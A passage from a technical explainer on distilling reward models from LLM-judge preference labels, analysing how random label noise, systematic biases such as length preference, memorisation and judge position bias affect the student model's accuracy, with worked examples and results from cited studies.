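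| Ratings replaced | Equivalent noise rate | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 12.5% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 25% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 37.5% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 50% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

The model still ranked most RewardBench pairs correctly when three quarters of its training labels were random. But small differences in the table mean little, because accuracy on the reasoning part of RewardBench rose from 61.9% with half of the ratings replaced to 72.4% with three quarters replaced, and the added noise is very unlikely to have caused that improvement.

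### Ratings that are all too high or too low

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested systematic shift noise, which they describe as a model of annotators who consistently overestimate or underestimate how strong a preference is. It did almost no harm. Even when it affected every label, accuracy on RewardBench was 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean labels.

Their definition doesn't match this description. Each affected rating moves one level up or down with equal probability, so a +2 becomes +1 or +3. This noise is mild and has no consistent direction. It can't reverse a preference, because a +1 can drop to 0, a tie, but never to −1. The experiment shows that a student can tolerate random errors in how strongly a response is preferred, but it doesn't test a uniform shift. Adding one level to every rating would favour whichever response the dataset lists first, which is a position bias.

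A truly uniform shift is harmless for a simpler reason when the judge rates one response at a time. Suppose two responses deserve ratings of $q_1$ and $q_2$, and the judge adds $c$ to both. The difference is

$$(q_1 + c) - (q_2 + c) = q_1 - q_2$$

A judge that rates everything two points too high therefore produces the same preference pairs as an accurate one. This holds even if the shift depends on the prompt. If the judge adds even more to poems, the scores of both poems in a pair rise equally.

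Compressing the scale also keeps answers in the same order, provided that the judge's leniency depends only on how many points are missing, although it shrinks the gaps between scores. The lenient judge in Zhu's study credited about a tenth of the missing points, so on average it would give 8.2 to an answer with eight of the ten points and 5.5 to one with five, shrinking the gap from 3 to 2.7.

A uniform shift does lose information at the end of the scale. If ratings stop at 10, a judge that adds two points gives a 10 to both an answer that deserves 8 and one that deserves 10. A judge that adds two points only to long answers has a length bias, which more pairs will not average out.

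### Close pairs

A judge's random errors are rarely spread evenly. In the invented example of 1,000 pairs above, run-to-run noise and position bias together produced 110 wrong labels, a noise rate of 11%. By the formula, training at that rate needs 1.6 times as many pairs. But all 110 errors came from 220 pairs on which the label was effectively a coin toss.

For a rule that applies equally to all 1,000 pairs, such as preferring working code, it doesn't matter where the noise falls, and 1.6 is about right. But some distinctions, such as between a sound proof and one with a subtle gap, may occur only in the 220 difficult pairs. The noise rate on those pairs is 50%, which can't be seen from the average, so the student can't learn these distinctions from any number of labels.

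Wu tested errors on close pairs by reversing the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, which nearly destroyed the signal. The smaller reward model then disagreed with its clean-label counterpart on 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% after reversing the 30% with the largest gaps and 20% after reversing a random 30%. However, reversing every close pair is a systematic error, whereas a judge that guesses on close pairs would get about half of them right.

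The result is also hard to reconcile with earlier work on the same dataset. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) sorted HH-RLHF by how strongly a group of reward models preferred the chosen response, and trained a new model on each tenth of the data. The model trained on pairs with a strength near zero learned almost nothing, with an accuracy of about 50%. It isn't clear why reversing such pairs should do so much damage.

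Fitting close pairs more tightly may not help either. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, compared two ways of sampling data for a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The model whose sampling gave weak and strong preferences equal weight was more accurate on test pairs than the one whose sampling gave more weight to strong ones (80.0% against 71.1%), but its answers beat those of a standard DPO model less often (57.8% against 62.4%). The researchers suspect that it overfitted noisy weak preferences.

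### Memorised labels

Averaging works because the student applies one rule to many pairs. But a large enough student can also memorize individual pairs, including mislabeled ones.

Suppose 10% of labels are wrong and the student has reached the best gap for clear-cut pairs, 2.2. Each correct label widens the gap with a force of 0.1 and each wrong one narrows it with a force of 0.9, so the two groups balance and the general rule stops changing. The student can still lower its loss by learning the mislabeled pairs as exceptions, for example by associating an odd phrase in one of them with a high score. A single pass gives it little opportunity to do this because it trains on each pair only once, but every further pass gives it another opportunity.

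Wang and colleagues found signs of both averaging and memorisation. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, changing only the order of the data. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the models' average score was higher for the response labelled worse. Many of those labels were probably wrong. In the validation set, GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 16.4% of the 500 pairs where the models most strongly contradicted it, and on 95.6% of the 500 where they most strongly supported it. GPT-4 is also an LLM judge, so some of its agreement with the reward models could come from shared biases.

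A standard reward model's accuracy on the original validation labels peaked after about 4,500 training steps and then declined, which the researchers attribute to overfitting the noise. Models trained with the suspicious labels corrected or softened were more stable.

*Command A* (2025), a report on a language model from the company Cohere, describes a more drastic effect, in which reward models memorised so heavily that their performance collapsed on a second pass over the same data. Repeated passes don't always cause a collapse. Afsharrad and colleagues made five in their noise tests and still got the gradual decline shown above. Their method did memorise to some extent. In a separate test with clean labels, it predicted the exact rating for 60.2% of training pairs but only 29.7% of new ones.

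The experiments by Wu and by Aouad and colleagues each used a single training pass, so they provide little evidence about what happens when a team reuses its labels. At a cent per label, buying new labels is usually safer than making a second pass over the old ones.

### Small datasets and rare topics

How well random errors wash out depends on how many pairs bear on the same distinction, which can be very few even in a dataset of millions. Suppose nine pairs test whether a response recommends the right knot for climbing, and each label has a 30% chance of being wrong. The chance that most of the nine labels are wrong is about 10%, compared with 30% for a single pair and under 2% for 25 pairs.

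If a dataset had 1,000 such topics with nine pairs each, most of the labels would be wrong on about 100 of them. This would barely lower overall accuracy, because common topics dominate the average. The student can sometimes use what it learned from other topics, for instance that correct answers tend to be specific, but this doesn't help when both responses are equally specific and only one knot is safe.

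### Reversals that depend on the content

The derivation also fails when the chance of a reversed label depends on the responses' content. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives each example its own error probability and points out that wrong labels dominate training wherever that probability is high. If the probability exceeds one half for some kind of pair, more labels only increase the student's confidence in the wrong answer.

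*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares reversing preference labels at random with reversing them according to response length, using DPO to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model on HH-RLHF. With the original labels, the scores implied by the model were 63.3% accurate. Reversing 40% of labels at random lowered accuracy to 57.0%, but reversing just 10% according to length lowered it to 51.7%, close to guessing. Accuracy didn't fall steadily as more labels were reversed by length (it was 54.3% at both 20% and 30%), so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) also found that the accuracy of DPO and similar methods dropped sharply as the share of feature-dependent reversals grew.

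## What limit does a systematic bias set, and can the reward model still beat its judge?

A reward model can become more accurate than its judge because training averages out errors that follow no pattern, but a systematic bias limits how accurate it can get. If a judge gives extra credit for length, a reward model that can detect length learns to do the same, and more labels only make it copy the bias more exactly. In experiments, students have often beaten the weak teachers that labelled their training data, but the margins in reward modelling were usually small, and most of the teachers were small trained models rather than prompted LLM judges.

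### Quality plus a bias

Write the judge's score for a response as

$$s(x,y) = q(x,y) + b\,f(x,y)$$

where $q$ is quality, $f$ is a feature such as length, and $b$ is the credit the judge gives for that feature. Suppose the judge's labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, so that $y_1$ wins with probability $\sigma(s_1 - s_2)$. Over many labels, the student's loss is lowest when its probability for each pair matches the share of labels in favour of $y_1$. That requires

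$$r_1 - r_2 = (q_1 - q_2) + b\,(f_1 - f_2)$$

A student flexible enough to do this on every pair learns the judge's score, apart from a constant for each prompt. The labels depend only on the sum of the two terms. If long answers really were better by $b$ for each unit of length, an unbiased judge would produce the same labels, so the student can't learn from them which part of the score is a mistake.

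### Three judges that are right 75% of the time

Let $Q$ be the difference in quality between the two responses in a pair and $L$ the difference in length. Suppose $Q$ and $L$ are independent standard normal variables. The first response is better if $Q > 0$, and the judge picks it if $Q + bL > 0$.

We can draw each pair as a point, with $Q$ on the horizontal axis and $L$ on the vertical one. The cloud of points looks the same in every direction. A vertical line through the centre separates the pairs in which the first response is better from the rest. The judge's dividing line also goes through the centre but is tilted by an angle $\theta$, where $\tan\theta = b$. The judge is wrong in the two wedges between the lines, which contain a share $\theta/\pi$ of the points. Its accuracy is therefore

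$$1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi} = 1 - \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}$$

Three judges can have the same 75% accuracy with different mixes of bias and random error. A noisy judge ignores length but reverses 25% of its labels at random. A biased judge gives length as much weight as quality ($b = 1$), so $\theta$ is 45 degrees and a quarter of its verdicts are wrong. A mixed judge has $b = 0.5$, which alone would make it right 85.2% of the time, but it also reverses 14.5% of its labels at random, so it is right on $0.852 \times 0.855 + 0.148 \times 0.145 = 75\%$ of pairs.

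| Judge | Weight on length | Random reversals | Judge's accuracy | Student's ceiling | Agreement with the judge at the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 0 | 25% | 75% | 100% | 75% |
| Biased | 1 | none | 75% | 75% | 100% |
| Mixed | 0.5 | 14.5% | 75% | 85% | 85.5% |

The noisy judge's student approaches 100% accuracy, for the reasons given in the previous section. If it estimates its two weights by simple averaging, its weight on length relative to quality is typically off by about $2.5/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ pairs. An error of that size gives about 92% accuracy with 100 pairs and over 99% with 10,000.

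The reward model trained on the biased judge's labels stays at 75% as more pairs are added. Those labels contain no random errors to average out, so the extra pairs only bring the model's weight on length closer to 1.

The mixed judge's student reaches 85% accuracy and stops improving. It beats its judge by ten points, but 15% of its rankings are still wrong, and more labels can't fix them. A team that saw the ten-point gain might wrongly conclude that the judge's errors were harmless.

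A small bias leaves the ceiling high, at 96.8% for $b = 0.1$. But small biases add up, and four independent biases of 0.25 each have the same effect as one of 0.5. The errors fall entirely on pairs in which the worse response has more of the favoured feature. With a length bias of $b = 1$, for example, the student is always right when the better response is longer, but only half the time when it is shorter.

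Besides reducing the reward model's accuracy, the bias makes the answers a team selects with it worse and longer. Suppose the quality and length of single answers are also independent standard normals. If a perfect scorer picks the best of 16 answers, its pick is on average 1.77 standard deviations better than a typical answer and about the same length. The reward model trained on the biased judge picks an answer that is on average only 1.25 standard deviations better and also 1.25 standard deviations longer.

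Real features are rarely independent of quality. If longer answers tend to be better, rewarding length causes fewer errors. With a correlation of 0.5 between $Q$ and $L$, the biased judge and its student would both be right 83% of the time instead of 75%.

### When the limit can move

The ceiling in the table assumes that the student can detect length, that length varies within the training pairs, and that training continues until the student fits the labels as well as it can. If any of these assumptions fails, the student's performance can differ from that ceiling.

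A student that cannot represent the feature cannot learn the bias. In the example, a student that can represent quality but not length would rise to 100% even when trained on the biased judge's labels. For any given difference in quality, the better response still wins more than half the time, because length is as likely to favour one response as the other. The bias acts as noise for this student, just as the effect of response order does for any student that scores responses one at a time. But length is hard to hide from a language model. Even a student that couldn't count words could learn the bias through something correlated with length, such as the number of headings.

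The judge's bias also drops out of the labels if the feature never varies within a pair. For example, when both responses are equally long, $b\,(f_1 - f_2)$ is zero and the labels depend only on quality. However, such labels don't train the student to ignore length, so its weight on length stays where pretraining left it and may affect its scores on new pairs with unequal lengths.

Pretraining can also make quality easier to learn than the bias. Suppose a student trains on the biased judge's scores, and its weight on quality approaches its final value at a speed of 1, while its weight on length does so at a speed of 0.1. After 3 units of training time, the weights are 0.95 and 0.26, so the student is 91.5% accurate. After 30 units, they are 1 and 0.95, and accuracy is down to 76%. The student beats its judge by a wide margin if training stops early, but further training removes nearly all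 of that advantage.

With the speeds swapped, the student is only 58.5% accurate after 3 units and then rises toward 75%. This case seems more likely for length, because length is far easier to detect than a gap in an argument. Pretraining probably helps more against errors that are complicated to describe, such as a judge's tendency to miss one kind of faulty reasoning.

### Which teacher errors the student copies

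Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Strong Model?*, analyze the role of learning speed when teacher and student are both linear regressions, so their scores are weighted sums of features. The teacher learns its weights from a limited number of noisy examples, then scores new examples for the student, which trains on each one once. The analysis is "spectral" because it splits the student's inputs into separate directions and orders them by how much the inputs vary along each. The student learns the directions with the most variation first and learns little along those with the least. With more labels or larger training steps, it also learns directions with less variation.

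The bound on the student's error has three parts. One comes from the limits of the student's training, and more labels can remove it.

Another comes from random errors in the teacher's weights. The student copies these errors at full size in the directions it has learned. In the other directions, the bound multiplies them by $4\delta^2$, where $\delta$ is a number below one half that also determines the cutoff. If $\delta$ is 0.1, the bound includes only 4% of the error in those directions. The student can therefore end up with less error than its teacher.

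The remaining part comes mostly from the teacher's blind spots, which are features that affect the correct score but that the teacher can't represent. Suppose the correct score gives a weight of 0.6 to whether an argument avoids circularity, and only the student can detect this. The student would learn that weight if it were trained on correct scores, but it learns a weight of zero from the teacher's scores because the feature doesn't affect them. If the features are uncorrelated and equally variable, the extra error is $\tfrac12 \times 0.6^2 = 0.18$, and even infinitely many labels would not reduce it.

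The teacher in this model is fixed and gives the same wrong score to the same response every time, so the "noise" that the student suppresses is not run-to-run noise. The teacher's errors fade because they are spread over many directions in which responses vary little, which makes them more like the railway mistake than a coin toss. A length bias is unlikely to fade this way. Responses vary a lot in length, so the student would learn that direction early and copy the teacher's wrong weight in full.

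Wu and colleagues also prove that the student beats its teacher once it has enough labels, but the proof assumes that neither model has a blind spot and that the task depends on only a few directions. More labels also move the cutoff, so the student copies more of the teacher's random error as it trains, and in their simulations students did best at an intermediate point. These results are for squared error on numerical scores and are probably only a rough guide to verdicts and the Bradley-Terry loss.

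Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reach similar conclusions with ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large weights. A teacher with too small a penalty fits the noise in its own training data, and a student with a suitable penalty can smooth out some of that noise. If the teacher's penalty is at or above the best level, no choice of penalty lets the student beat the teacher in this way.

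They also show that a student can beat even a well-tuned teacher if the student's penalty suits the task better. In the example above, suppose the student fits the biased judge's scores, $Q + L$, with the same penalty on both weights. Both weights shrink equally, so the ranking stays the same and accuracy stays at 75%. If the student penalises only the weight on length, with a strength of 1, that weight halves and accuracy rises to 85%. The labels contain no reason to penalise length more than quality, so this preference has to come from the student's design or pretraining.

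The paper's third mechanism also relies on pretraining. The student learns an easy, task-specific feature from the teacher and keeps a harder, pretrained feature that the teacher couldn't learn. In all of these models, the student beats its teacher either by removing random error or by using knowledge that isn't in the labels.

### Experiments with weak teachers

The best-known experiments on this question come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small language models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and trained larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. For comparison, they trained a copy of each larger model on the correct labels. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered:

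$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{copy trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

A performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0 means the student is only as good as its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it is as good as it would have been if trained on ground-truth labels.

Students beat their teachers in almost every setting, but by how much depended heavily on the task. On language tasks such as judging sentiment or answering science questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On reward modelling, with human comparisons from ChatGPT's training data as the correct labels, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%. If a teacher were right on 60% of pairs and the copy on 70%, a typical student would be right on about 61%.

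The researchers also compared kinds of error directly, in an experiment that closely matches the three judges. They trained linear classifiers on the internal features that one model computes for science questions. Some teachers used only part of the features, so a student with all of them could copy their mistakes perfectly. These students were barely more accurate than their teachers. Other teachers were correct labels with enough flipped at random to match the first teachers' accuracy, and their students became much more accurate than the labels. When the researchers randomly flipped some of the labels from a teacher that used 300 features, the student recovered roughly that teacher's original accuracy, much as the mixed judge's student levels off at 85%.

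In a more extreme test, they added a sentence to every prompt that revealed the teacher's label. This made the teacher trivial to copy, and the average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002. They also built labels that were wrong on exactly the longest prompts, and the students learned this error much faster than the errors of a real small model. The test varied the length of the input, not of a chatbot's answer, but the result suggests that students easily learn a rule based on length.

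Real weak models make errors that are harder to copy. Burns and colleagues found that larger students agreed less with their teachers' mistakes than smaller students did, even though larger models should fit any labels better. They suggest that pretrained models have trouble imitating the errors of smaller models, at least with limited data.

The students did copy some errors, though. In reward modelling, when the student was much larger than its teacher, its accuracy on human labels often rose and then fell within a single pass through the data. Stopping at the peak would have raised the PGR by about 5 percentage points, but finding the peak requires correct labels. Training the student first to write the responses in the dataset, without any preference labels, raised the PGR by 10 to 20 points, which agrees with the theory that prior knowledge helps. Both steps together would have brought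 the PGR to 30 to 40%.

It is uncertain how well these findings apply to LLM judges, because the judge is usually larger than the student. A GPT-4-class judge labels pairs for a student of perhaps 3 billion parameters, whose pretraining is unlikely to have taught it much about quality that the judge doesn't know. The kind of error also differs. The teachers in these experiments made mistakes mainly because they were too small. An LLM judge's preference for long answers is a much simpler pattern than those mistakes, and a student of any size can copy it.

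### Do the gains carry over to other datasets?

In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used the same design for reward models only. They trained reward models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on half of a preference dataset, had them relabel the other half, and trained 8-billion-parameter students on the relabeled half. They repeated this with two model families and six datasets, three about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. They tested each student on its source dataset and on the two others of the same type.

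According to the paper, students that do well on the source dataset often fail to transfer. The percentage of the gap recovered can also exaggerate a student's success on the source dataset. One Qwen student, trained with an extra loss that rewards confident predictions, recovered 1,537.5% of the gap on PKU-SafeRLHF. The teacher was right on 87.97% of the test pairs, the copy trained on the original labels on 88.05%, and the student on 89.20%. The percentage is so large because the student's 1.23-point gain over its teacher is divided by a gap of 0.08 points, or about one of the 1,222 test pairs. On another harmlessness dataset, the same student was 0.39 points worse than its teacher.

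PGR is therefore uninformative when the teacher is almost as good as the copy. It can also fall far below zero. One student lost 3.4 points on Anthropic's helpfulness data and got a PGR of about −1,300%.

The students' accuracies look better than the paper's title suggests. Students trained without the extra loss beat their teachers in 9 of 12 cases on the source dataset and in 22 of 24 cases on other datasets. In the remaining two, one student tied with its teacher and one scored 0.04 points lower. Many of these gains were small, and some didn't match the gain on the source dataset. For example, a Llama student gained 3.1 points on Anthropic's harmlessness data but nothing on RAIL, another harmlessness dataset. Students trained with the extra loss scored below their teachers in 5 of the 24 cases on other datasets.

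On the target dataset, ordinary students trailed models trained on that dataset's own labels by 6.4 points on average, compared with 1.0 on the source dataset. Most of this shortfall comes from changing datasets, which differ in their prompts, response styles and labelling rules. Students trained on the source dataset's original labels still trailed by 5.2 points, so the weak teacher's labels account for only about 1.2 points.

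That last figure fell to 0.2 points when Le and colleagues penalised students for moving their internal representations far from the pretrained ones. This is more evidence that a student's prior knowledge can limit what it copies from a teacher.

The teachers in this study were small reward models, each trained on between about 4,000 and 58,000 labelled pairs. Much of their error is probably random, the kind that a student should in theory suppress. A prompted LLM judge is not trained on the dataset, so its errors may be more regular. One of the six datasets, UltraFeedback, gets its original labels from GPT-4, so "accuracy" on it partly measures agreement with another LLM judge.

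### Distilled students against prompted judges

Zhou and colleagues tested prompted judges and the reward models distilled from them on the same benchmarks. The reward models were built on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and trained on responses to 10,000 instructions. The plain reward models learned only from the judge's verdicts. The RM-Distiller models also learned from the judge's numerical scores, its improved versions of rejected responses, and answers the judge wrote itself.

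| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench, hard part | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge | 82.4% | 48.2% | 50.8% |
| Its plain student | 70.3% | 13.6% | 50.2% |
| Its RM-Distiller student | 79.5% | 32.2% | 57.9% |
| Qwen3-14B as judge | 83.9% | 52.1% | 54.2% |
| Its plain student | 71.8% | 19.8% | 52.5% |
| Its RM-Distiller student | 80.2% | 34.6% | 57.7% |

Neither plain student beat its judge on any of these three measures, but they did beat their judges on some parts of the benchmarks. On the reasoning part of RewardBench, for example, GPT-4o's student scored 81.0% and GPT-4o scored 75.1%. Training may have averaged out the judge's random errors, or the student may have learned some feature that happens to separate right from wrong answers in that part.

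Both RM-Distiller students beat their judges on IFBench, which tests whether a response follows detailed instructions. The ceiling applies to students that learn only from the judge's verdicts, but these students also learn from what the teacher can write, because the teacher rewrites rejected responses to follow the instructions. A model that misses a broken instruction when it compares two long answers may still be able to fix the mistake when asked to revise one of them.

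On the hard part of RM-Bench, where guessing would give 50%, a plain student scored 13.6%, so it has learned a rule that picks the wrong response in most of these pairs. Its judge, GPT-4o, scored close to chance, so the student looks much more biased than the judge.

A student can become more biased than its judge if it detects a surface feature more easily than quality. Suppose the judge is perfect and the student can see only length, in a dataset where length and quality have a correlation of 0.5. Longer responses win two thirds of the comparisons, so the student learns to prefer them. It is right on 67% of similar pairs, and always wrong when the shorter response is better. The judge's bias therefore sets only one of the limits on a student's accuracy, and a small student may never get near that limit.

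### Why agreement with the judge is not enough

Teams often test a distilled reward model on held-out pairs labeled by the same judge. This test shows how well the reward model predicts the judge, but it can't show that the model is better than the judge.

Suppose the judge is right on a share $j$ of pairs, and the student agrees with it on a share $a$. The student's accuracy is $j$, plus the share of pairs on which it corrects the judge, minus the share on which it replaces a right verdict with a wrong one. The last two shares add up to $1-a$, so the student's accuracy must lie between

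$$j - (1-a) \quad \text{and} \quad j + (1-a)$$

When the judge's accuracy $j$ and the student's agreement with it $a$ are both 75%, the student's accuracy can be anywhere from 50% to 100%. The noisy judge's student is at the top of this range because every disagreement corrects one of the judge's errors. Another student with the same agreement could be at the bottom, if it disagreed only on pairs the judge got right. You need reference labels to tell these students apart. If a student agrees with its judge on every pair, the two are equally accurate.

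High agreement can prove that a student has copied its judge's mistakes. If the judge is right on 75% of pairs and the student agrees with it on 90%, both must give the same wrong verdict on at least 15% of pairs. Burns and colleagues regularly found students that agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they could tell that some errors had carried over.

In *Codifying the Judge*, the student models that agreed more with GPT-4 did worse on an independent benchmark. The study replaces an LLM judge with short Python programs that score responses by measurable properties. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 candidate programs, and the researchers kept the most accurate ones and combined their votes. For each of two datasets, Prometheus and JudgeLM, they then trained one copy of a small Qwen model on GPT-4's labels and another on the programs' labels for the same pairs.

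| Training dataset | Labels from | Held-out pairs from the same dataset | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 97.2% | 52.2% |
| Prometheus | Programs | 92.2% | 55.8% |
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 90.2% | 57.5% |
| JudgeLM | Programs | 82.8% | 61.6% |

GPT-4 also labeled the held-out pairs, so the third column measures agreement with GPT-4. At 97.2% agreement, the student's true accuracy on Prometheus pairs can differ from GPT-4's by at most 2.8 points. The programs' student could be up to 7.8 points better or worse than GPT-4, so its lower score in that column is not evidence that it is the worse reward model.

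Its higher RewardBench score is weak evidence that it is the better one. Guessing scores 50% there, and Zhou and colleagues' plain students, built on the same Qwen model, scored over 70%, so all four students in the table were poor at judging unfamiliar pairs. The programs were also not independent of GPT-4, since *Codifying the Judge* selected and tuned them on validation pairs from the same datasets.

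The pattern across types of question isn't stable either. On Prometheus, the programs' student did better at ordinary chat (79.3% against 68.4%) and reasoning (60.6% against 55.7%), but worse on the benchmark's harder chat questions (30.0% against 38.8%). In an earlier version of the project, *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), a 2-billion-parameter Gemma student showed the reverse, doing better at ordinary chat and reasoning with GPT-4's labels and better on the harder chat questions with the programs' labels.

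## What happens to a judge's position bias?

A reward model that scores one response at a time isn't given the order in which the judge read the responses, so shuffling that order turns the judge's position bias into random noise in the labels. The reward model does inherit the bias if one model's responses usually come first in the judge's prompt, or if the reward model itself compares two responses in one prompt.

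### How shuffling turns the bias into noise

Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *DIAL*, treat position bias as a bonus $b$ that the judge adds for one of the two places. If the judge's scores for the responses are $s_1$ and $s_2$, it prefers $y_1$ with probability

$$\sigma(s_1 - s_2 + b) \ \text{ if } y_1 \text{ comes first}, \qquad \sigma(s_1 - s_2 - b) \ \text{ if } y_1 \text{ comes second.}$$

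A negative $b$ favours second place.

Suppose the better response scores 1 point higher and the judge adds 2 points to whichever response comes first. Without the bonus, the better response would win 73% of the time. With it, the better response wins 95% of the time when it comes first, $\sigma(3)$, and 27% when it comes second, $\sigma(-1)$. The student can't distinguish the two cases, so if the order is random it fits their average, 61%, which corresponds to a gap of 0.45 instead of 1. The better response still scores higher, but the bonus weakens the signal as much as reversing 26% of the labels at random would, and the student needs about four times as many pairs.

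The better response's probability of winning, averaged over both orders, stays above one half however large the first-place bonus $b$ is. When the true gap $g$ is above zero, the better response wins from first place with probability $\sigma(b+g)$ and loses from second place with probability $\sigma(b-g)$, which is always smaller.

Small gaps shrink by a larger factor than big ones. With the same bonus, a gap of 3 shrinks to 1.83, or 61% of its size, while a gap of 1 shrinks to 45% of its size. Cai and colleagues note that labels averaged over both orders therefore generally fit no single set of Bradley-Terry scores. As with random reversals, this can change a ranking when few responses are compared directly, but here one large gap can end up bigger than a chain of smaller gaps that originally added up to more. Suppose responses A, B, C and D have scores of 3.5, 3, 1.75 and 0, and the data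 compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. The fitted gaps put A 1.77 above D and B 1.83 above D, so B outranks A despite its lower score.

A judge at temperature zero can behave more abruptly. If it always picks the response with the higher total, a position bonus of 2 decides every pair whose scores differ by less than 2 and has no effect on the other pairs. Shuffling the response order then makes the labels on the close pairs random, and the student learns nothing from them.

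Shuffling the order of the responses cancels only the part of the bonus for coming first that both responses would get. Suppose coming first adds 2 to a confident response's log-odds of winning, but only 0.5 to a hesitant one's. If the two are equally good, the confident response wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 38% when it comes second, or 63% on average. The reward model can detect confidence, so it learns to favor confident responses.

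### When one model's responses always come first

Suppose a team compares a new chatbot with an old one and always puts the new one's answer first. If the judge adds 2 points to the first answer's score, the new chatbot wins 88% of comparisons between equally good answers, and 73% of those where the old chatbot's answer is better by 1 point. The reward model can't see the order, but it can probably recognise the new chatbot's style from its headings or stock phrases. If so, it fits the labels best by adding 2 points for that style.

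More labels don't help in this design, because a judge that adds 2 to the score of whichever answer comes first produces the same data as a judge that overrates the new chatbot by 2. Cai and colleagues prove a more general version of this result. Showing some pairs in both orders would distinguish the two judges, because only the first judge's preferences depend on the order.

Partial imbalance also biases the student. If the new chatbot's answer comes first in 80% of pairs, it wins 73% of comparisons between equally good answers, and the student learns to give it a reward bonus of about 1.

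A fixed order can easily arise by accident, since many datasets store the preferred response first. RewardBench does this, so Norman and colleagues shuffled its pairs before testing their judges. Otherwise, a judge that favours the first response would have looked more accurate than it is.

### Shuffle, average or discard?

Lee and colleagues had good reason to average the judge's probabilities over both orders. PaLM 2 Large chose the same position in both orders for 18% of summary pairs, and PaLM 2 XS, the smallest model, did so for 56%. In those cases, PaLM 2 Large chose the first position 94% of the time, while PaLM 2 XS chose the second 99% of the time.

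Averaged labels were useful even when they came from the smallest model, PaLM 2 XS. Human raters preferred the summariser trained with those labels to the version before that training 68% of the time, compared with 71% for the large model's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. The reward model trained on PaLM 2 XS labels matched human choices on 66.4% of pairs, while PaLM 2 XS itself matched 62.7%. With the large model, the reward model did worse than the judge that supplied its labels (74.2% against 78.0%). We would expect this pattern if much of the small model's error was noise, although the reward models and judges were tested on different pairs.

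Another common approach is to query both orders and discard the pairs on which the verdicts conflict. The methods compare as follows for a gap of 1 and a bonus of 2, assuming that the judge's two verdicts are independent draws from the probabilities above:

| Method | Judge calls per pair | Pairs kept | Better response's share of the labels | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | 100% | 61% | 0.45 |
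| Averaging probabilities | 2 | 100% | 61% | 0.45 |
| Averaging log-odds | 2 | 100% | 73% | 1 |
| Discarding conflicts | 2 | 29% | 88% | 2 |

Averaging probabilities gives the same fitted gap as random order because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the average label, but averaging gives a less noisy estimate. If the judge's probabilities are available, averaging their log-odds is better. The log-odds here are 3 and −1, and their mean, 1, equals the true gap.

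Discarding pairs whose verdict changes with the order also removes the position bonus $b$. If the true quality gap is $g$, the odds of winning both comparisons rather than losing both are $e^{g+b} \times e^{g-b} = e^{2g}$, so $b$ cancels. Every fitted gap is twice the true one, which leaves the ranking unchanged. But this method discards 71% of pairs with a gap of 1 and only 27% of those with a gap of 3. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, notes that real judges' position bias is also strongest when the responses are close in quality. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, Norman and colleagues' figures imply discarding 12.7% of pairs on MT-Bench and 38% on the harder JudgeBench. The student would then see few examples of the distinctions that are hardest to learn.

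Discarding doesn't remove other biases either. In the earlier invented set of 1,000 pairs, it would drop 170 pairs and raise label accuracy from 75% to about 80%, but all 140 stable errors would remain, including those caused by length.

A second call to label the same pair in the opposite order is more useful when more of the judge's error comes from position. In the 1,000-pair example, labelling a pair in both orders gives about as much information about a general rule as labelling 1.3 different pairs once. The same two calls could label two different pairs, so a team with plenty of unlabelled pairs should label each pair once, in random order. In the example with a bonus of 2, where the bias is much stronger, a pair labelled in both orders is worth almost four labelled once. The second call also makes sense when pairs are scarce.

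### How large is the bias in 2026?

Norman and colleagues found that position bias varied widely between judges on MT-Bench. The first response's win rate differed from 50% by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4, 9.4 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The researchers turned off built-in reasoning for several models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2, so those models may be less biased in normal use.

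A judge's average lean towards one position can hide order effects that cancel out. A judge that favours first place in half of its close pairs and second place in the other half has an average lean of zero, yet swapping the responses changes many of its verdicts. When the order is random, the number of verdicts that change determines how much noise the student gets. The average lean matters more when one model's responses always come first.

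The size and direction of the bias also depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But when *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on news summaries, its verdict depended on the order in 908 cases. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary there, in 273 of its 329 order-dependent cases, but in Yagubyan's comparisons the first response won most of its verdicts on 21 of 29 questions. A team therefore can't rely on published figures to correct its own labels.

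Small open models can show much more position bias when the responses in a pair are similar in quality. *Codifying the Judge* reports that swapping the order of such pairs changed 40% to 94% of verdicts from judges with 1 to 14 billion parameters, but none from Python programs that score each response alone.

### Students that compare two responses

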